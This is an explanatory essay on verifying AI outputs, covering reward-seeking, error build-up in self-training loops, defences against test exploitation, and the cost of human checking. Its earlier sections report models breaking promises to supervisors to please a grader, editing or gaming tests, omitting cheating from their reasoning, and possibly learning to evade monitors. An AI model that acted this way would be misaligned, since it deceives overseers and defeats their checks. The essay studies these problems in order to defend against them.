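Without representing the checker, a model can repeat a trick that once earned a reward. It can also learn to infer what the checker rewards and optimize for it. The second behavior is more worrying because fixing one weakness in the checker would only lead the model to search for another.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this habit by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated checker that scores them in training. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one behaviour while users or developers preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will behave differently.

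The design requires the grader's preference to conflict with what users or developers want. If the documents described only the grader's preference, a model might reasonably assume that users wanted the same thing and adopt that preference.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

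| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about the grader changed its behaviour by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late in training. In tests of coding style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use, later versions also followed the grader's preferences more on average, though the size of the trend varied by test. The models' preferences among users, developers and an invented law changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

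Training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit tests had a similar effect. It raised the model's average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The o3 results come from one training run of an old model, and OpenAI did not release these versions. The results show that reinforcement learning can produce this habit, but they don't measure how common it is in models that people use.

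### When accepted errors shape later candidates

When tries are independent, a false accept does limited damage because it doesn't affect later tries. But if a system keeps the candidates it accepts, one error can affect everything that follows. Suppose a search keeps only its best program, and a faulty program gets the top score by exploiting the checker. Every later proposal then starts from the faulty program, and a correct program can replace it only by beating its inflated score.

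Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model a system that repeatedly generates candidates, checks them, stores the accepted ones and retrains on them. In each round, a share *M* of the candidates is correct and new, a share *U* is wrong, and the rest repeat correct answers that the system already has. With *t* and *f* again standing for the true-accept and false-accept rates, the share of new additions that are wrong is about

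*fU* / (*tM* + *fU*).

As the system finds the easier answers, *M*, the share of candidates that are both correct and new, falls. Suppose the checker accepts every correct candidate and 1% of wrong ones, and half of all candidates are wrong. When *M* is 10%, 4.8% of additions are wrong. With the same checker, this rises to 33% when *M* is 1% and 83% when *M* is 0.1%, because the system has fewer correct answers left to find.

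Keeping wrong additions below 10% would require a false-accept rate of at most 2.2% when *M* is 10%, and at most 0.02% when *M* is 0.1%. A checker that was good enough at the start of a project may therefore accept far too many wrong answers near the end.

The formula assumes that candidates within a round are independent, that the checker judges each one independently, and that the same new answer rarely appears twice in a round. It also counts a wrong answer every time the checker accepts it, but a correct one only the first time. So if the same errors recur, the formula overstates the contamination of a collection that stores each answer once.

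Retraining can make matters worse. In the simplest version of the model, each round multiplies the ratio of a stored answer's probability to that of an answer the system hasn't found by *e*<sup>η</sup>, where η is the strength of training. If η is 0.5, this ratio grows by a factor of about 22,000 in 20 rounds. The increase is the same whether the stored answer is correct or a false accept. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that the generator may then never produce a correct answer it could have produced at the start.

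They also analyse a remedy that pulls the generator partly back towards a fixed starting point in every round. If the strength of this pull, λ, is 0.25, the stored answer's extra advantage levels off at *e*<sup>η/λ</sup>, or about 7.4, instead of growing without limit. The generator can then still produce other answers, but the wrong answers already in the collection stay there. The model describes probabilities, not the weights of a real neural network, so it explains how errors could spread but can't predict how fast.

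Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found evidence that false accepts build up on hard problems. They asked experts to recheck mathematical solutions that an automatic checker had accepted for training. The experts found that 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong when a model had needed two attempts to get a usable result, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Using two language-model judges instead of experts gave error rates of only 24% and 13% for the five-to-eight group.

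Collecting more of these solutions did not help. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 21.7% on five mathematics benchmarks after training on results from two attempts per problem. With 16 attempts, it had three times as much training data but averaged 20.7%. The difference is small, and false accepts may not be the only cause. Rao and colleagues also argue that training becomes less stable when a model learns from solutions it would rarely write.

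### What each defence prevents

Fresh random inputs stop a program from fitting a fixed set of tests, much as fresh random numbers protect Freivalds's test. In the example with ten stored answers, drawing new tests from a large range for every candidate would make the stored answers useless. But fresh inputs don't fix a weak oracle, such as a sorting test that checks only the order.

Hiding the tests stops a system from reading them and writing a program to match. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful exploitation fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. A system that receives a score after every try can still fit its program to hidden tests, since the search for ten stored answers used only scores. A project therefore needs a final set of tests whose results never go back into search or training. Scoring the winner on that set also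 gives a result that isn't inflated by the luck that helped it win.

A checker that the generator can't alter rules out tampering. Zhong and colleagues let models read the tests but restored the originals before scoring. Restoring them helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly edited the tests, but programs could still treat the tested inputs differently from other inputs. Proof kernels get similar protection by reading an inert export instead of running the submitted code.

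Isolation also limits the damage from attempts that no one foresaw, as in AISI's impossible task. It doesn't remove the tendency to try, so a record of attempted access is still useful. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a program search run by AI agents and publishes audits of evaluator access alongside its results.

A sound checker has no false accepts. Ten thousand or 10 billion attempts to prove a false theorem will all fail, and no wrong answer can enter the training data. In the model by Avestimehr and colleagues, false rejects only slow the system down, provided every correct answer keeps some chance of acceptance. This is a strong reason to use certificates or formal proofs where they exist. But search and training will still favour wrong answers that are accepted because of a bug in the checker's code or a gap in the specification.

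Audits of accepted work can catch exploits that the other defences miss, and they are most valuable before training begins. In the earlier training example, about 5% of accepted attempts used the shortcut at the start. Inspecting 60 randomly chosen accepted attempts at that point would have had about a 95% chance of revealing the shortcut before training made it common.

The audit has to be more reliable than the checker. On ImpossibleBench, language-model monitors detected 86% to 89% of exploits in short contest programs, but only 42% to 65% in larger software projects. Asking a model about its own cheating is even less reliable. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results.

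Giving a model an acceptable way to fail can reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's exploitation rate on contradictory software tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Instructions can matter as much. On contradictory contest problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test.

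Developers can also penalise exploitation during training. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra but did not build training tasks to match the planted-shortcut test. Astra's result of zero on that test therefore suggests that the effect of the training extended to a new situation. But its reasoning during the test often raised the possibility that the task was deliberately impossible, which makes it harder to know how the model would behave elsewhere. METR warns that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

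## When checking costs more than generating

A checker that never makes a mistake is still no help if using it takes more work than doing the task by hand. This often happens when the checker is a person, because AI systems write much faster than people can read.

### The break-even point

Let *g* be the cost of generating one candidate and *v* the cost of checking it. As before, *p* is the probability that a candidate is correct, and *t* and *f* are the checker's true-accept and false-accept rates. It takes 1/(*tp*) candidates on average to get one that is correct and accepted, so each such answer costs

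(*g* + *v*) / (*tp*).

There are two other costs. Someone has to write the specification or the tests, which costs *S* and serves *n* answers. Each wrong candidate that the checker accepts also does harm *h*. The full cost of a correct answer is therefore

(*g* + *v* + *f*(1 − *p*)*h*) / (*tp*) + *S*/*n*,

and the scheme is worthwhile if this is less than the cost of doing the task by hand.

Suppose generating a candidate answer takes no time, doing the task by hand takes an hour, and a person can review a candidate without error in 20 minutes. If a quarter of the candidates are correct, the person reviews four on average to find a correct one, which takes 80 minutes, longer than doing the task by hand. With these review and task times, generating and reviewing candidates saves time only if more than a third of them are correct.

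A quick automatic filter can change the result. If 25 of 100 candidates are correct and the filter discards 50 of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones, half of the rest are correct, and finding each correct answer takes an average of 40 minutes of review. The filter doesn't have to be very accurate. Even if it also discarded five of the correct candidates, the average would rise only to 45 minutes.

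Time spent fixing accepted errors or writing the filter can cancel this gain. If the reviewer accepts one wrong candidate in ten, and each takes five hours to fix, that adds 30 minutes to every correct answer, for a total of 70. If instead the filter takes ten hours to write and serves only 30 tasks, it adds 20 minutes to each, which erases the saving. A fair comparison would also count the harm from mistakes people make when they do the task by hand.

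The average *p* can be misleading when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose *p* is 0.8 on half of the tasks and 0.2 on the other half, for an average of 0.5. A reviewer who keeps going until a candidate passes takes 25 minutes on an easy task and 100 on a hard one. The average is 62.5 minutes, which is longer than doing every task by hand. After one rejection, the task is probably hard, and the next candidate has only a 32% chance of being correct, just below the one in three needed for another review to save time. The best plan is to review one candidate and do the task by hand if it fails, which takes 50 minutes on average.

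### Wei's law

People disagree about how often checking is the easier job. Wei is on the optimistic side and proposed a "verifier's law" in 2025, which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties make a task verifiable in this sense:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
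4. The verdict closely reflects the solution's real quality.
5. The checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei reasons that a model learns most when it can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of information. One example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1, which AlphaEvolve worked on. The problem has all five properties, and Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

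The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits the law's general prediction. It also suggests that the fifth property isn't essential, since a proof kernel only accepts or rejects. An AI system can still measure its progress, though, by counting the intermediate results it has proved.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with. *benchmarking real work* similarly argues that tests of how long a software task AI can complete contain too few "fuzzy" tasks, which are hard to evaluate but common in long software projects.

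AI can also improve at tasks that are hard to verify. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how 12 models, released over three years, each tried to reproduce the same piece of research. Their attempts improved steadily, and what looked like a sudden new ability was the continuation of a trend. The earliest attempts were so poor that it would have been very hard to build a check to score them. This is only one task, but it shows that how verifiable a task seems can depend on how good the attempts are.

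### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks P and NP give many people the idea that checking is easier than solving. He points out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP would therefore mean only that checking is easier than solving for some of those problems, which is a much weaker claim than that checking is easier in general.

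Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" will do, but no checker can decide for every program whether it will stop. For example, a short program could try each even number above 2 in turn and stop if it found one that isn't the sum of two primes. Checking whether this program ever stops means settling Goldbach's conjecture.

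A commenter on the post suggests a more practical example. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm from the result alone that it is the product of exactly two primes.

Several replies point out that the generator in these examples provides no evidence. The second check becomes easy if the generator supplies the two primes as a certificate. Someone who asks for a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. One commenter suggests accepting programs with no loops or recursive calls (calls a function makes to itself), because such programs always stop.

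Another reply is that Wentworth compares producing a single program that stops with deciding whether any given program stops, which are different problems. If the generator and the checker face the same yes-or-no question, checking can't be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the generator's evidence and solve the problem itself.

In a related result, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compared finding true statements about a program, such as "this variable is never negative", with checking proposed ones. They proved that finding them is harder if the list of possible statements is infinite. If the list is finite, the two problems are equivalent, because a tool that can check statements can find the true ones by trying each in turn. This equivalence doesn't take running time into account, so it holds even for a list of a trillion statements.

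In the longest exchange in the comments, one commenter argues that people believe checking is easier than generating because of everyday work, not because of P and NP. The commenter's examples are that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

Wentworth replied that these checks are easy only because nobody expects them to catch everything. If missing an error in a paper meant a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review one. Checking gets harder when someone is trying to fool the checker, because the checker must handle every possible input, while the other side needs only one that gets through. Writing secure software, for example, is easier than confirming that someone else's software is secure.

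The commenter answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work requires only a reasonable chance of catching a problem. Finding a security flaw may be hard, but someone who claims to have found one can prove it by carrying out the attack. The commenter had also looked at entries from a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once someone pointed them out.

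Another commenter objected that this doesn't help with the claim a user most wants to check, that the code has no flaws. An AI system can list many confirmed flaws without showing that there are no others.

Both sides are right about some tasks. Checking is usually easier than generating when the user can insist on evidence, reject anything unclear and tolerate an occasional error, as with factoring. Wentworth's argument applies when the user has to judge whatever answer arrives, when the claim is that something is absent, and when a single missed flaw would be disastrous, as with confirming that a long program contains no deliberate back door.

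### When nobody knows what to look for

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) applies the argument to shopping. Wentworth expects that close research into almost any item at home, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, would reveal flaws worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws. Wentworth believes that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, would consider such cases rare, and that this disagreement explains why Christiano is more hopeful about handing safety research to AI.

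One commenter on the post argues that a few minutes of research are worthwhile if they lead to a good refrigerator, even if months of research would have found a better one. The commenter also says that learning more about popular products usually reveals clever features rather than flaws.

Other commenters note that "which refrigerator is best for me?" isn't a problem in the mathematical sense, because no one can fully state what the buyer wants. A slow program for a hard mathematical problem can at least try every possibility, but no one can write even a slow program for this question without a full statement of what the buyer wants, and faster checking wouldn't supply one.

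Wentworth also gives the example of a company whose product works only if all 100 employees do their parts correctly. The product fails at launch, and the person who built one small connector can't tell whether it was to blame, even afterwards, because finding out would be a large project of its own. In this case the specification may be clear, but the person lacks the information needed to check the work.

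### Why a check can be expensive

The tasks that people often describe as "hard to verify" are hard for different reasons, and the reason determines what would help.

The refrigerator has no agreed specification. *benchmarking real work* distinguishes this from cases where the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether someone has met it. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help when the goal is unclear, because they may disagree. The user has to decide what counts as success, and may need to see a few candidates first.

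A claim about all cases can be clear and still take a lot of work to check. A comment on Wentworth's first post gives the example of confirming that a plan contains no hidden message. Someone who finds a message can show it to others, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out, because they may have looked in the wrong places. More testing provides more evidence, but only a proof can establish that there is no message.

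Some answers are hard to check only because the outcome isn't known yet. A forecast for next June is nearly impossible to judge today but takes seconds to judge in July. Such tasks lack the second of Wei's properties, speed, but can have the third, scalability, since 10,000 forecasts can come due on the same day. The delay slows training and postpones corrections, but it may add almost no work to each check.

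Experiments can also be slow and expensive. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Someone has to recruit people, keep them on the diet and compare them with others, and each new diet needs its own trial. Wentworth adds that a reader can check a single medical paper for signs of bad statistics, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to show that its result is true.

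If only a few people can judge an answer, their time limits how many answers can be checked. An expert may need just ten minutes to see that a proof is wrong, but it is hard to repeat that check thousands of times. Forecasts have the opposite problem. Filters help most when experts are scarce, because removing bad candidates early saves the experts' time.

Checking is hardest when nobody can observe the result. A program may mishandle a line of input without any visible sign, and the maker of a connector can't see what happened inside a failed product. Reviewing doesn't help until someone adds a way to observe the missing fact, such as a log or a sensor.

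One task can have several of these problems. A company's long-term strategy may take ten years to play out, and even then there may be no agreed goal to judge it against and no way to tell whether a different strategy would have worked better.

### When cheap writing meets human readers

arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without peer review, relies on volunteer moderators. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that people used to face a practical limit on how fast they could write papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded it. AI tools have removed that limit. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

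The September 2026 submissions to arXiv led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. If each ticket took ten minutes, they would take about 1,500 hours, or a month of full-time work for nine people. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

Submissions kept growing despite the limit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 new papers in October, 4% more than in September. The number might have been higher without the limit, and one month is too short to judge the limit's effect. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that large collaborations can easily get around the limit by taking turns submitting, because it applies only to the author who submits the paper.

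Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of published science to the time volunteers can spare rather than to how much science people are doing. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. The limit is the same for a researcher with five good papers as for one with five bad ones. It could still improve the average paper if authors choose their two best, but the rule doesn't require that.

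Other restrictions came earlier. Singh (2025) reports that from 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section accepted review articles and position papers only with proof that a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. This saves moderators work by relying on peer reviewers, whose time is also limited. SocArXiv, a similar server for social science, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that the pause was partly meant to ease the pressure on moderators.

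Maintainers of open-source software have a similar problem with bug reports. The bug-hunting agent that Maaz and colleagues built wrote 984 reports for $5.56 each, or about $5,500 in total. Suppose a maintainer needs 20 minutes to assess each report and their time is worth $60 an hour. Assessing all the reports would take 328 hours and cost nearly $20,000.

If 56% of reports are valid, as the researchers found, each valid bug would then cost about $46. The person running the agent would pay only $10 of that. The other $36 is the value of the time spent by maintainers, who didn't ask for the reports. The sender therefore has little reason to filter the reports first, unless the maintainers refuse unfiltered ones. Naziri and colleagues filtered theirs, and maintainers rejected very few, but more than a third were still waiting for an answer.

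The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that people should stop reviewing AI-generated code and leave both the writing and the reviewing to AI. A careful developer writes a few hundred lines of code a day, and a language model can write as many in seconds. Monperrus predicts that reviewers who can't keep up will burn out, review less carefully and end up approving everything.

Monperrus gives no measurements of how much reviewers miss as their workload grows. The prediction is plausible, but the remedy works only if the AI reviewer catches what the AI writer gets wrong, and language models often make the same mistakes. People could also take a middle course and check the specification, the tests and a random sample of the code instead of reading every line.

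### An economic model of the gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the shortage of checking to hold back the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people can.) They compare two costs for every task. The cost of automating it is

difficulty / (computing power × knowledge),

and the cost of having a person verify the result is

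the expert's wage × feedback delay / the expert's experience.

The feedback delay, the time it takes to learn whether an answer is correct, is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment in a new company. More computing power shortens the first delay but not the second. Experience shortens the second, but experienced people are more expensive. If an expert checks work twice as fast as a colleague but earns three times as much, each of the expert's checks costs 50% more.

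An AI agent takes over a task when automating it costs less than a person's wage. People verify the result if that costs less than the budget for checking. This sorts tasks into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

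In the model, only the agents' work in the Safe Industrial Zone adds to production. Work in the Runaway Risk Zone uses up resources and builds up hidden risk, but companies do it anyway because they keep the gains while others bear much of the harm. In the earlier example, each correct answer takes the equivalent of 70 minutes once the harm from wrong answers is included, compared with an hour by hand. A company that doesn't bear that harm counts only 40 minutes, so it goes ahead.

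Catalini and colleagues expect the problem to get worse, partly because companies are automating the junior jobs in which people learn to judge work. Their paper cites a fall of around 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI, according to Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*. Senior experts add to the problem when they record what they know, because AI developers can use those records to train systems that replace the experts.

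The conclusion that people will fall behind depends heavily on the paper's definitions. Once a program can do a check, such as running a unit test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it from verification to ordinary work that machines can take over. "Verification" then means whatever only people can do, so people's time will always limit it. This definition excludes the work of the Lean kernels that checked 17 million lines of proof in a few hours, but includes that of the people who compared a few lines of Mathlib with the Riemann hypothesis.

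The paper also assumes that unverified work adds nothing to production, which is too pessimistic for low-stakes tasks. If 95% of an agent's answers are correct and a wrong one takes ten minutes to fix, fixing errors takes an average of 30 seconds per answer, so a 20-minute review of each answer would waste time.

Catalini and colleagues measure the danger by the "measurability gap", which is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. This measure can miss the danger entirely. Suppose that, out of ten tasks, agents can do numbers 1 to 6 cheaply and people can afford to verify numbers 5 to 10. Each group contains six tasks, so the gap is zero, but nobody can afford to check the agents' work on tasks 1 to 4. The size of the Runaway Risk Zone would be a better measure.

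The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how many tasks are in each zone. Its most useful point may be that the people who decide to skip a check often don't pay for the errors. Catalini and colleagues recommend making companies liable for the harm, which would lead the company to include the missing 30 minutes in its calculation.

### Making a task cheaper to check

The person who sets a task can often make the answers easier to check. The simplest way is to require evidence with the answer, such as a certificate. Open-source maintainers, for example, could require every bug report to include a short script that reproduces the reported behaviour. Checking a report by running its script in an isolated environment takes a minute instead of 20, and maintainers can immediately return any report whose script doesn't work. They still have to judge whether the behaviour is really a bug, but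 only for reports that pass this check.

The evidence has to support the claim that matters. Yang lists web search as easy to verify because a user can click a link to see whether it is real. A working link shows that the page exists, but the user still has to read it to find out whether it supports the answer.

Splitting the work into parts that can be checked separately also reduces review time. Suppose a program has ten parts, each of which is correct 90% of the time, independently of the others, and reviewing the whole program takes 20 minutes. All ten are correct only 35% of the time. If the AI system rewrites the whole program after every rejection, getting a correct program takes about 57 minutes of review on average, or 37 if the reviewer stops reading at the first mistake. If the reviewer can approve each part separately and send back only the faulty ones, the average falls to about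 22 minutes.

This works only if each part has its own specification and the parts fit together. Two correct parts can still fail when combined, for example if one measures distance in metres and the other in feet, so the whole program still needs a short test. Separate tests would also have helped the company with 100 employees, because a part that had passed its own test would have been less likely to be at fault after the launch.

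A third option is to do the hard part of checking in advance. Wei notes that an answer key makes it trivial to check answers to a competition problem, and that good test cases spare people from reading the code. Programming websites such as LeetCode use test cases in this way. Preparation sometimes removes only part of the work, though. A list of famous Dutch soccer players would help someone check answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but they would still have to look up any name that wasn't on it.

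*90% of human expertise is not verifiable*, by Pareto, a company that develops training tasks for AI, reports that an expert may spend 30 to 40 hours creating one task with its checker, and that in one project about 70% of the tasks then needed adjusting, often because they were too easy or too hard. Pareto has a commercial interest in describing this work as difficult. If its estimate of the hours is about right, a checker that takes 35 hours to create and saves 20 minutes per use must be used more than 105 times before it saves time overall. A checker could easily be used that often in training, where a model may attempt the same task thousands of times, but this is unlikely for a one-off report.

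The last option is to restrict what the generator may produce. Another comment on Wentworth's first post gives the example of websites that let users format text. HTML, the language of web pages, can contain harmful code, and it is hard to confirm that a piece of HTML is safe. Many sites therefore accept only markdown, a simple notation for things like headings and bold text, which is much easier to make safe. The ban on loops similarly makes it easier to ensure that a program will stop.

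Every restriction also rules out some good answers. A program without loops always stops, but it can't process a list of unknown length. Programmers can relax this rule by allowing loops with a fixed maximum number of repetitions. The program is still guaranteed to stop, although it may take a very long time. A site that accepts only simple markdown is easier to keep safe, but its users can't publish an interactive chart.
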